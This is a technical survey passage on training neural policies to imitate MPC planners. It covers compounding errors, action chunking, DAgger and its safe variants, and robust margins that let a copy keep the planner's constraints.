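The two-system argument works only if the learner doesn't know which system it faces. An engineer who knows the system is A can choose a value of $k$ that makes the deviation shrink. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the dynamics could consider only students that keep the system stable, though searching for one may take a lot of computation.

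An engineer with a planner can also run it on states that never occurred in the recordings. At $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0$, A's expert sets $u_1$ to $-0.12$ and B's sets it to $0.095$, so one query is enough to tell the two apart. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a safe copy of an MPC planner, but it is a reason not to train the copy only on ordinary recordings. LeCun's proposed agent also has a world model, but the training he describes for its policy module only reduces the distance between the module's actions and the planner's.

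More varied recordings help even if the learner doesn't know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of a smooth clone grows at most in proportion to $T$ if the expert's data spread smoothly over the states around its usual path. In the example, some recordings would then have a nonzero $p$ and show how the expert responds to it.

Other ways around the problem use a different kind of student. In the simpler system $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.05\,x_t + u$, the student doesn't know the sign. One of the actions $u = 1.05x$ and $u = -1.05x$ brings $x$ to zero immediately, while the other multiplies its magnitude by 2.1. A student that alternates between them brings $x$ to zero within two steps. A student whose actions can't depend on the time step can choose between them based on the size of $x$, but near zero it has to switch so abruptly that its policy is no longer smooth.

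A student can also pick one of the two at random each time. Its average deviation still grows by 5% a step, as fast as if it did nothing in the version with a plus sign. But if it starts 1 millimetre off and the limit is 1 metre, it must guess wrong ten times in a row to break the limit, which happens in about one run in a thousand. The average is high because those rare failures are enormous, so its growth here greatly overstates the risk of a violation.

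Diffusion policies also have randomness that depends on the state, which may partly explain why they do well in robotics even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy deviated less than a plain clone, and did better still when it committed to four or eight actions at a time.

None of these changes to the student is enough if the machine may be unstable on its own. In that case, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that grows as $2^T$ over $T$ steps until the error reaches its maximum. At that rate, an error would grow about a millionfold in twenty steps. The bound applies even to students that act randomly, respond abruptly or remember the whole run, although the construction needs a state with enough dimensions. To avoid this growth, the learner needs different data or some knowledge of the dynamics.

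### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot policies use action chunking: they predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explain why this can stop errors from compounding. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react to its own deviation, so it can't amplify it. If the robot is stable by itself, the deviation dies out in the meantime.

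The chunk has to be long enough for this to happen. In system A, if $q$ starts at zero and the student doesn't react, a deviation in $p$ first grows to about 1.6 times its original size and takes 19 steps to fall below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues prove that the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability and the policy's smoothness. With chunks of at least that length, the student's trajectory error is at most a constant multiple of its imitation error, however long the run. The theorem also assumes that the chunks come from a policy that would be stable in some model of the machine, though the model doesn't have to be accurate.

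Their measure of trajectory error sums the squared differences between the student's and the expert's states and actions, capping each step's contribution at 1, and averages the total over runs. If that average is $J$ and the expert always stays at least $m$ away from the limit, with $m \le 1$, the chance that the student breaks the constraint is at most $J/m^2$. For $J = 0.0001$ and $m = 0.1$, that is 1%. If the expert drives right at the limit, $m$ is zero, and a small trajectory error no longer limits how often the student breaks the constraint.

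Chunking can be harmful when the machine isn't stable by itself. Zhang and colleagues found it "disastrous" in a simulation of a running two-legged robot called HalfCheetah. A car has a milder version of the problem. After a small steering error, its heading stays wrong and it drifts further across the road until someone corrects it. Robot arms often avoid this because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the strength of that controller's response affects the growth of cloning errors.

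The student policy can also break a constraint between observations. At 20 metres per second, a car that commits to ten actions of a tenth of a second each travels 20 metres before it can respond to a pedestrian.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested whether the benefit really comes from making fewer decisions. They compared chunking with a delayed student, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an older observation. These are the shares of simulated tasks that each student completed, on a set of 90 tasks called Libero-90 and on a precise tool-hanging task:

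| Student | Libero-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the latest observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from an older observation, fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action from an older observation, random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

The delayed students make as many decisions as the plain one, so fewer decisions can't explain their advantage. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation helps because less error had built up when the student made it, so it looks more like the training data. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, they show that a plain student's error can grow as $2^T$. With chunks or a delay of $k$ steps, they bound the growth by $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided the student predicts the expert's actions well that far ahead. For $T = 20$ and $k = 10$, the factor is about a million for the plain student and 121 with chunks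 or a delay. They attribute the rest of chunking's benefit on the tool task to an averaging effect, since the student learns to predict each action from several observations.

Part of the improvement in the table may not carry over to students that copy planners. The demonstrations came from people, who pause and hesitate in ways that the current state doesn't explain, and older observations help predict those pauses. An MPC planner that chooses its action from the current state alone doesn't produce such pauses. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested experts of both kinds. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, compounding errors made committing to several actions worthwhile only with the smallest dataset (100 demonstrations), where four actions worked best.

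Zhang and colleagues did find a clear benefit from chunking on the tool task, also with small datasets (50 or 100 recordings of a trained policy that reacts only to the current state). All these experiments measure whether the robot finishes its task. A robot that knocks something over and then hangs up the tool still counts as successful, so the results are only indirect evidence about constraints.

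### Recording the planner's corrections

A planner that drives well rarely shows how it would recover from a mistake. Zhang and colleagues study a simple fix, adding random noise to the planner's actions during some of the recordings. The noise pushes the machine off course, and the planner steers it back. The training data pair each state with the action the planner intended, not the noisy action the machine carried out.

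For the braking car, noise would add states slightly off the recorded path, where the planner brakes a little harder or more gently than usual. The student could then learn how braking depends on speed and distance.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the recordings are noisy, the trajectory error grows at most in proportion to $T$ times the student's error on the combined data. The machine doesn't have to be stable by itself, as long as the planner keeps it stable. The method works because the noise enters through the controls, as the student's errors will, so it moves the machine most in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. The recordings therefore contain the most information about those directions. The other half should be free of noise so that the data also cover the planner's normal path.

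On HalfCheetah, where chunking failed, noise made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues added disturbances of up to about 0.4 to controls that range from $-1$ to 1. Students trained on the clean, planner-style labels improved about as much as with methods that repeatedly ask the expert for help, even though they collected all the data before training began. Students trained on the noisy actions did very badly.

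These experiments measured performance rather than constraint violations. But Cao and Borrelli's racing results suggest that better training states can also reduce violations, even for policies trained by plain imitation.

Noise can push a planner past its own limits during recording. This does no damage in simulation, but the engineer would need soft constraints or less noise to keep collecting usable data. The proof also assumes that the expert's actions change smoothly from state to state, and Zhang and colleagues note that MPC doesn't strictly satisfy this. Its actions can change abruptly where a constraint starts to restrict them, so the guarantee may not hold near the limits.

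## Asking the planner to correct the student in the states it reaches

Adding noise to the planner's actions requires guessing where the student will go wrong. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, instead runs the student to see which states it reaches. The planner works out what it would have done in each of those states, and the student trains again with them included. This counters the third premise of the case against inheritance, because the training data now includes the states the student reaches.

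### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy as the first student.
2. Run the current student several times for $T$ steps. At each step of round $i$, let the planner take the controls instead with probability $\beta_i$.
3. For every state in those runs, record the action the planner would choose there, whichever of the two was driving.
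4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new student on the whole dataset, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $N$ rounds, then keep the student that does best in validation.

The planner usually drives throughout the first round ($\beta_1 = 1$), so the first trained student is a plain clone. In the simplest version, the student does all the driving after that. Other versions reduce the planner's share gradually, for example by half each round.

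The proof that this works treats training as $N$ rounds. In each round, the learner picks a policy before it is known which states that policy will reach, and the loss is the policy's error on those states. If the learner always picks the policy that best fits all the earlier rounds, its average loss comes within roughly $1/N$ of the average loss of the best single policy over the same rounds. At least one of the $N$ policies must do as well as the average, so its error on the states it reaches by itself is nearly as low as the best single policy's average loss.

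This step requires a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single minimum. The linear students used in 2011 could meet that condition. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to networks, though the theorem can still serve as a guide.

### What one mistake can cost

Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, DAgger produces a student with

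$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{planner}) + uT\varepsilon + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the best single policy disagrees with the planner on the states the learned policies visit, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the future cost if the planner then takes over.

To see where $uT\varepsilon$ comes from, suppose the student chooses the first $t$ actions of a run and the planner chooses the rest. Raising $t$ by one gives the student one more action. This changes the cost only if the student disagrees with the planner in that state, and then by at most $u$. Going from $t=0$ to $t=T$ takes $T$ such changes, which add at most $uT\varepsilon$ in total. A plain clone has only the weaker $T^2\varepsilon$ bound because its error rate is measured in the states the planner reaches.

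Suppose a run's cost is 1 if it violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Then $J$ is the chance of a violation, and $u$ is how much one wrong action raises that chance if the planner takes over afterwards. Adding a constant to a probability can make the bound useless, but the $O(1)$ term shrinks roughly in proportion to $uT/N$, so extra rounds can make it small.

Leaving that term aside, with $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chance of a violation is at most 0.5% if $u = 0.05$ and at most 10% if $u = 1$. The 10% figure is also the bound on a plain clone's chance of ever departing from the planner at that error rate. The better guarantee therefore depends on the planner's ability to recover from the student's mistakes. DAgger's $\varepsilon$ may also be larger than the plain clone's, because the student has to match the planner over more varied states.

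The braking car shows how $u$ varies within one run. Suppose the student releases the brakes for a tenth of a second. If the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 10 metres from the wall, it coasts 1 metre, and the planner can still stop it by braking at 5.6 m/s². If it is moving at 2.5 m/s and is 0.625 metres away, it coasts to 0.375 metres from the wall. Stopping would then take 8.3 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 8 m/s². So this mistake adds no risk in the first second and a half of the stop, but makes a crash certain in the last half-second.

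As stated, the theorem uses the largest $u$ over all the states the student visits, which is 1 here, but its proof also works with the average added risk per wrong action. If the student is equally likely to release the brakes at any of the 20 steps, a quarter of its mistakes are fatal, so the average is 0.25. A planner that left more room before the wall would lower this average.

The bound still grows with the length of the run. With $u = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it reaches 10% after 2,000 steps, or 200 seconds at ten decisions a second. Like the bound for plain clones, it is also not useful for a steering angle, because the student never matches the planner's angle exactly.

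### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated steering round a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. The student computed its steering from a shrunken image of the game, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

A student trained only on the person's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the student almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. Staying on the track is a constraint, so this is direct evidence that training on the states the student itself reaches helps it respect a constraint, though the evidence comes from only one track and a human expert rather than a planner.

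In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario right next to one. The clone would get stuck against obstacles. DAgger added those positions to the dataset, along with the planner's actions for escaping them, and later students learned to get free.

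The best DAgger student travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, so many runs still ended early. During its training, the planner's share of the play halved every round. When the student instead played alone in every round after the first, the average was 2,980. Ross and colleagues suspect that the early students filled the dataset with repeated examples of Mario stuck in one place, and that the planner, when it occasionally took control, moved him into new situations.

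### Why a planner is a better teacher than a person

When DAgger uses a human expert, the person has to keep indicating how they would drive while the student controls the car, without feeling the effect of their own actions. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that people drive badly under these conditions, so their labels are poor, and that the work soon exhausts them.

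A planner has neither problem. *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning* (Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues, 2022) notes that an engineer can get the planner's action for any desired state by solving the optimisation problem for that state. The planner can label a recorded run overnight and in any order, so it doesn't need to keep up with the car.

Labelling states with a planner still takes computing time. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) imitated a planner that swings a hanging rod upright by turning a motorised arm. Each solution took 0.11 seconds on average and up to 0.73 seconds, and training used about 1.2 million labelled states. An ordinary DAgger student already handles well many of the states it visits, so labelling all of them wastes much of this time.

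Their remedy is to give the network a second output that predicts how long the rod will take to reach its target. If a run is going well, the prediction should fall by 0.03 seconds at every 0.03-second step. Where it stalls or jumps, something has probably gone wrong, and the planner labels states around that point. The network's only input is the current state, so it can't keep the prediction falling by counting down. This method matched DAgger's performance in about a third of the training time and with less than half the data.

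From 1,000 random starting states in simulation, the finished student succeeded in 95.7% of runs and the planner in 95.8%. However, the student's last layer is a safety filter, so the result doesn't show whether better training states would have preserved the constraints without the filter.

An agent built to LeCun's design keeps its planner, so it could also label the states its own policy reaches. But it has only one world model and can't plan anything new while using that model to label old states, which partly defeats the purpose of training the policy.

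### Errors that DAgger weighs wrongly

DAgger changes the states in which training compares the student with the planner, but the loss still compares only their actions. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows how badly this can go with the example of a car driving beside a cliff. If the car drives off the cliff at once, the expert becomes very easy to imitate, because from then on the expert just goes straight.

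Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps. A student that drives off the cliff on the first step and agrees with the expert from then on has an error rate of 0.1%, while a student that stays on the road but disagrees harmlessly ten times has an error rate of 1%. The first student therefore scores better under DAgger's objective. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since with $u = 1$ the bound on the first student's chance of a violation is $1 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$.

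Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, estimates how serious each mistake is. The student drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action, then the expert finishes the run. Training uses the cost of the rest of the run, so an action that sends the car over the cliff gets a very high cost even if the expert is easy to copy on the way down. The exact Q-loss applies a similar idea to a planner's predicted costs.

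This approach has its own weakness, because the costs assume the expert will drive afterwards. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert can manage the short road, so heading for it has a low cost. A student that can't drive as well learns to take the short road and eventually falls off, even though it could have driven the long one safely.

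Labels are also of limited use once a violation is unavoidable. At 20 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, a planner with hard constraints finds no feasible plan and so produces no label, and one with soft constraints can only brake fully and crash. Braking fully may be the best action available, but copying it only reduces the speed of the crash. To prevent the crash, the student has to brake earlier, and DAgger gives those earlier states no extra weight.

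A student with a low average violation rate can also fail every time in a particular situation. Suppose one run in fifty contains a hairpin bend, and the student always leaves the road there but nowhere else. Its chance of a violation is 2% per run, which may satisfy the bound, but the car is still unsafe for people who live on that bend. More rounds will add more examples of the hairpin, but they will still be a small part of the data, and a student that can't fit everything may fit them poorly.

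### Letting the student drive without letting it crash

DAgger can label a dangerous state only after the system has reached it. A crash in simulation does no damage, and engineers who copy an MPC planner normally have a model to simulate with. On a real machine, a student early in training could do damage before the planner can correct it. The random mixing in step 2 doesn't prevent this, because the planner takes control at random times, whether or not the student is in danger.

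Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the student's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. The expert drives in those states, and only those states go into the dataset. Zhang and Cho tested the method in a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a rule-based controller that knew the other cars' positions, while the student saw only camera images.

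Even a plain clone completed its test laps when this network switched control between it and the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the student drove the test tracks perfectly without the expert, and it improved much faster than with ordinary DAgger. The tests lasted at most three laps per track, too few to show how rare its failures had become.

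Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object to using one threshold everywhere. A steering error that is harmless in the middle of a wide road can cause a crash beside a wall, so any fixed limit is too strict in some places and too loose in others. Comparing actions can also be misleading, because an undertrained student sometimes matches the expert's action by chance in a state unlike those it was trained on.

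EnsembleDAgger therefore trains several networks on the same data. The student may act only if the networks' average action is close to the expert's and their individual actions vary little. Wide variation indicates that the state is unlike the training data. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer had explained in *DropoutDAgger* (2017) that engineers can get a similar measure of confidence from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units and measuring how much its output varies.

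In a pendulum experiment, the agreement rule let the student act only in states near those it had already trained on, while the action-comparison rule also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, the agreement rule produced better students for the same loss of performance during data collection. The HalfCheetah task has no definite unsafe states, so that experiment measured the robot's score.

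The agreement rule depends on the assumption that familiar states are safe because the expert keeps its distance from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when the expert has to pass close to danger to do its job. If a racing planner clips the edge of every bend, for example, its most dangerous states are also among its most familiar. The rule would then let the student drive where a small error takes it off the track.

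*TubeDAgger* replaces these tests of the student's actions with a test of its state. Before training, it computes a tube around the expert's recorded runs. The student keeps control as long as its state stays well inside the tube, even if it acts differently from the expert. On four simulated tasks, *TubeDAgger* reached similar final performance with fewer handovers than either EnsembleDAgger or LazyDAgger, a refinement of SafeDAgger that uses separate thresholds for taking and returning control.

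If the tube is too narrow, the expert is in control nearly all the time and the method amounts to cloning. If it is too wide, the student rarely triggers a correction and training stops too early. The method also has to track how far through the run the system is, to pick the right part of the tube. Even a tube that follows the expert closely measures how familiar a state is, rather than how safe, unless engineers check it against states they know to be unsafe.

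*CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on EnsembleDAgger, points out that having the expert supply an action at every step avoids the delay while a person reacts. A slow planner causes a similar delay. If it needs 0.7 seconds to produce an action, a car at 20 m/s travels 14 metres before the planner can take over. Zhang and Cho also trained their second network to predict large errors one second ahead, and the results were similar.

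*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* lets a student drive and collect data only if it is certified to always return to the path in a linear model of the car. If a newly trained student isn't certified, the method looks for nearby weights that are, and keeps the previous student if it finds none. On a small real car, adding DAgger reduced a plain clone's typical sideways error from 5.7 to 4.7 centimetres and the best student's from 4.3 to 3.9, slightly less than the planner's 4.2.

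This certificate doesn't rule out the car crossing the edge of the road on its way back to its path. The limits on the car's position were soft, and the planner was available during data collection to take over if the student got into trouble. Even the plain clone had a certificate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the restriction contributed.

Engineers can also collect recoveries without letting the student drive. At each step, *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) draws a random limit on the size of a push, computes the most dangerous push within that limit, and adds it to the expert's action. As with random noise, the dataset records the expert's intended actions. It contains far more recoveries from near-violations than random noise would produce, because most random pushes on a wide road are harmless. But the pushes come from a model of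 what is dangerous, and the student's own mistakes may take it to different states.

All these methods trade some of DAgger's coverage for safety. If the planner always takes control when the student is a metre from the edge of the road, the dataset will contain recoveries from a metre away but none from 10 centimetres. That is enough only if the finished student never gets closer than a metre. Coverage can matter a great deal. In Cao and Borrelli's racing experiment, plain clones left the track far less often when trained on states from a safer run.

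### A proof for linear systems

Ahn and colleagues prove that a student trained on the states it reaches can satisfy every constraint with high probability. They use forward training, a predecessor of DAgger that Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, which trains a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns the planner's actions in the starting states. That policy then drives one step from new starting states, and the second policy learns the planner's actions in the resulting states. The third trains on the states the first two lead to, and so on. Each policy trains on the same distribution of states it will meet when the student runs, but a run of a thousand steps needs a thousand policies.

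To get a proof about constraints, Ahn and colleagues change the planner. They replace ordinary MPC with a robust version that keeps every constraint even if something pushes the state by up to $w$ at each step. In a linear system, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, an error of $\Delta u$ in the action pushes the next state by $B\,\Delta u$. The planner therefore treats the student's mistakes like gusts of wind, and it can absorb them as long as

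$$\|\Delta u\| \le \frac{w}{\|B\|}.$$

The student no longer has to match the planner exactly, which makes the result usable for steering angles.

The planner absorbs these pushes by obeying stricter limits than the real ones. Suppose its corrective feedback leaves at most $\tau\rho^k$ of any push after $k$ steps, with $\rho$ below 1. If a new push arrives at every step, the total deviation is at most

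$$w\tau\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) = \frac{w\tau}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and pushes of 1 centimetre, the planner has to stay 10 centimetres inside the real limits.

The second change reduces the number of policies. After enough steps, the planner brings the state into a region around the target where no constraint affects its choice. There its action follows a linear formula, the linear quadratic regulator, which engineers can calculate in advance. Ahn and colleagues stop training once all their test runs have reached this region and use the formula from then on.

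They prove that, for a chosen failure level $\delta$ and enough demonstrations, training succeeds with probability at least $1-3\delta$. A successfully trained controller satisfies every constraint throughout the run from at least a fraction $1-2\delta$ of random starting states. With $\delta = 0.01$, these lower bounds are 97% and 98%.

The total number of demonstrations the theorem requires grows roughly as $1/(w\delta^2)$, so halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples it. For a run of 30 steps with $\delta = 0.01$, $w = 0.1$, $\|B\| = 1$, actions of at most 10 and a million candidate policies, the formula requires about 35 billion starting states for every time step. This bound is very pessimistic, since a few hundred demonstrations were enough for good results in the paper's experiments.

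The proof also assumes that the dynamics are exactly linear and free of disturbances, and that every run starts in a state where the stricter planning problem has a solution. Every candidate policy must respect the action limits, the planner's own policy must be among the candidates, and training must find the candidate that fits best. A large enough network can represent a linear MPC planner exactly. If a student leaves the permitted states during training, the method labels the state it reaches with the planner's action at the nearest permitted state.

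The experiments compared forward training with cloning on simulated systems that become unstable without control. In three dimensions, the clone's cost was more than 40 times the planner's even with 900 demonstrations, while forward training kept the cost below 1.2 times the planner's. In five dimensions, the clone's cost was more than 240 times the planner's, while forward training kept it below 1.13 times with half as many demonstrations. With the switch to the linear formula, 180 demonstrations brought the cost within about 3% of the planner's. The planner in these tests had no terminal constraint, so the results support the training method more than the theorem. On several two-dimensional systems, Ahn and colleagues saw little difference between forward training and plain cloning.

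## When constraint satisfaction provably survives copying

The proof for linear systems depends on a planner that leaves room for the student's errors. Control engineers also use this idea for nonlinear systems, and it provides the strongest case that a copy can keep its planner's constraints. The student has to stay within a known distance of the planner's action, and the planner has to be cautious enough to tolerate errors of that size. The student doesn't need to know the constraints.

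Ordinary copying meets neither condition. Some methods are designed to meet them, and *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* distinguishes those that strictly preserve a guarantee from those that preserve it only with a certain probability.

### A planner that allows for error

Suppose the braking car is 10 metres from the wall and travelling at $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.49$ m/s. Its planner now treats the wall as 1 metre nearer than it is, so it brakes at

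$$\frac{90}{2 \times 9} = 5 \text{ m/s}^2 .$$

A student that brakes steadily at 4.5 m/s² needs $90/(2 \times 4.5) = 10$ metres, so it stops just as it reaches the real wall. Without the margin, the planner would brake at 4.5 m/s², and a student that braked any more softly would crash. The extra metre therefore gives the student a tolerance of 0.5 m/s².

The general argument sets a stricter test than that calculation because it compares the student with the planner in the same state, rather than with the planner's own stop. After 5 metres of braking at 4.5 m/s², the car is going faster than the planner would have allowed, so the planner would now brake at 5.63 m/s², and the student's error has grown from 0.5 to 1.13 m/s². A student that stays within 0.5 m/s² of the planner in every state it reaches has to brake harder as the planner's braking increases, and it stops within about a centimetre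 of the imaginary wall.

In general, suppose engineers can prove that the planner keeps every constraint even when something adds an error $d_k$ of size at most $\eta$ to each of its actions:

$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\; \pi_{\mathrm{MPC}}(x_k) + d_k\big), \qquad |d_k| \le \eta .$$

If a student's action is within $\eta$ of the planner's in every state the student visits, it behaves exactly like this planner with some sequence of errors, so the proof also covers the student.

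The proof is by induction over time steps. If the planner has a valid plan in the current state, any action within $\eta$ of its chosen one leads to a state where it again has a valid plan. The student takes such an action at every step, so if the planner has a valid plan in the first state, it has one in every later state. The planner doesn't have to run alongside the student, because the proof only needs these plans to exist.

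The difficulty is in designing a planner that tolerates a useful amount of error, and then showing that a particular network stays within it.

### Margins that grow along the plan

Hertneck and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure for nonlinear systems:

1. Choose $\eta$ and design a planner that tolerates action errors of that size.
2. Solve the planner's problem in many states and train a network on the answers.
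3. Run the network from new random starting states, and compare its action with the planner's at every step.
4. Accept the network if enough runs stay within $\eta$ throughout. Otherwise, train it again.

A fixed margin like the car's extra metre isn't enough for the first step. In the last few centimetres before the imaginary wall, a car that has braked slightly too softly needs more than its maximum of 8 m/s² to stop in time. The planner then has no valid plan, so the proof fails, even though the real wall is still a metre away.

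Hertneck and colleagues avoid this with a margin that starts at zero and grows along the plan. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of a limit that one action error can use up, and let $r$, which is less than 1, be the factor by which corrective feedback can shrink a deviation at each step. The $k$-th predicted state has to satisfy

$$H_x x_k \le 1 - \epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k = \epsilon\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{k-1}).$$

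At the next time step, the planner can reuse its old plan. The state that was $k+1$ steps ahead is now $k$ steps ahead, so its required margin falls from $\epsilon_{k+1}$ to $\epsilon_k$. This frees $\epsilon r^k$, which is exactly enough to absorb what remains of the latest error after $k$ steps of correction. The terminal set must also absorb the error left at the end of the plan.

The method needs a feedback rule that can bring nearby paths together, but uses it only to calculate the margin. An older robust design did not account for such feedback and calculated its margin from worst-case error growth. On the example reactor in Hertneck and colleagues' paper, the older design would have tolerated an action error of at most $10^{-41}$. No network could meet this limit, because it is far smaller than the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic.

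Their own design tolerated an error of 0.0051. The controller holds a chemical reactor at an unstable operating point by adjusting a coolant flow between 0 and 2, so the tolerance is about a quarter of 1% of the range. With $\epsilon = 0.0022$ and $r \approx 0.9956$, even this small tolerance requires the last of the planner's 180 predicted states to stay about 27% inside the real limits.

### What the trial runs prove

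Hertneck and colleagues solved the planner's problem in 1.6 million states and trained a small network with about 100 hidden units on the solutions. Each of the 34,980 trial runs passed only if the network's output stayed within $\eta$ of the planner's until the system reached a region around the operating point where a simple controller is known to be safe.

The share of test runs that pass is only an estimate of the true share, $\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the estimate can be. If a share $\tilde\mu$ of $p$ independent runs pass, then with confidence at least $1-\delta$,

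$$\mu \ge \tilde\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2p}} .$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 34,980 runs, the last term is 0.87 percentage points. Subtracting it from the 99.87% of runs that passed gives a guarantee, with 99% confidence, that at least 99% of starting states are safe.

The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The network then chose an action in 3 milliseconds, while the planner took 0.71 seconds. A standard linear controller would also be fast, but it has no such guarantee on a nonlinear system, and in one example run its cost function value was more than three times as high.

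The result probably understates how safe the network is. About 45 runs failed the test, but a run fails as soon as one action differs from the planner's by more than $\eta$, even if the run breaks no constraint. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when nearly all runs pass, and an exact binomial calculation would raise the lower bound to about 99.8%. To meet a stricter target, showing that 99.9% of starts are safe, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.6 million runs even if every one passes, while the exact calculation requires about 4,600.

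But the procedure can also make a network look safer than it is. It adds runs when the test fails and eventually retrains the network, which gives a poor network several chances to pass by luck. The 99% confidence strictly holds only for a single test with the number of runs fixed beforehand. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* also sets the permitted error in advance and alternates between training and verification until a network meets it, so its confidence level would need a correction for repeated tests.

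Testing complete runs accounts for covariate shift because the comparison happens in the states the student reaches. The number of test runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables describe the state. However, the guarantee holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as in the test. If the unsafe 1% of starting states lie close together and a machine usually starts there, the guarantee provides little assurance for that machine.

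### Bounding the error in every state

Instead of testing sample runs, engineers can try to bound the network's error everywhere. Take any state and the nearest training state, a distance $h$ away. Suppose the network's error is at most $e$ on the training states. Between the two states, the planner's action changes by at most $L_{\mathrm{MPC}}h$ and the network's by at most $L_{\mathrm{NN}}h$, where the two constants are the fastest rates at which those actions can change. The network's error in the new state is therefore at most

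$$e + (L_{\mathrm{MPC}} + L_{\mathrm{NN}})\,h .$$

This is within the tolerance $\eta$ if every state has a training state within

$$h = \frac{\eta - e}{L_{\mathrm{MPC}} + L_{\mathrm{NN}}} .$$

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* proved in 2025 that constraint satisfaction survives copying when the planner's actions never change faster than some fixed rate. In 2026, Alsmeier and colleagues relaxed that condition, allowing the planner to violate it in states that take up no volume. For example, a boundary line has no area, so a car pushed by random gusts has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

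The method was tested on a simulated reactor with four state variables. The error tolerance was 0.05, or 10% of the controller's range, and the training error was meant to stay at or below 0.01. With rates of 3.15 for the planner and 3.5 for the network, every state needed a training state within 0.006, which required 6.4 million training states. The network cut the average time to choose an action from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds. In 100 test runs of 160 steps, it violated no constraints, and its largest error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the tolerance.

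The certificate relies on an estimate of the planner's fastest rate of change. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 sampled states, and a sample can miss the states where the planner's output changes fastest. The certificate also requires the nearby training state to lie in the same smooth region of the planner's policy as the new state, which dense data alone don't ensure. A planner that jumps between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right can't meet the conditions if the jump is larger than $2\eta$, because no continuous network can approximate it closely enough.

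*Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* handles planners with several best actions. It first trains a network to estimate the planner's optimal cost from each state, then trains the student to minimise the immediate cost of its action plus the estimated cost of the next state. If there is an obstacle ahead, this loss is low for steering left or right and high for driving into it. The planner uses tightened constraints and penalises slack, so its optimal cost reflects violations. A student that minimises this loss exactly approaches a safe policy as the data grow, and one that minimises it approximately still has a stability guarantee. This guarantee relies on the information about constraints in the student's loss, so it requires more than copying actions.

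### How large the network has to be

A network that is too small can't meet any useful tolerance. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, give the first explicit network sizes that are enough to keep an MPC planner's guarantees. Their result covers linear systems.

One method adjusts the training labels and leaves the planner unchanged. If the permitted actions run from $-1$ to 1, it clips each label to between $-1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. A network output within $\epsilon$ of the clipped label then stays within the original limits.

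The proof that the state stays within its limits relies on the planner's optimal cost falling at every step. A small action error slows this fall. If the error is small enough, the cost never rises above a chosen level $\gamma$, and every state with an optimal cost below $\gamma$ satisfies the constraints. The planner tolerates this much error without any tightening of its state limits, though the tolerance can be small. In an example whose state consists of a position and a speed, the largest permitted action error was 0.0078 on a range of 2.

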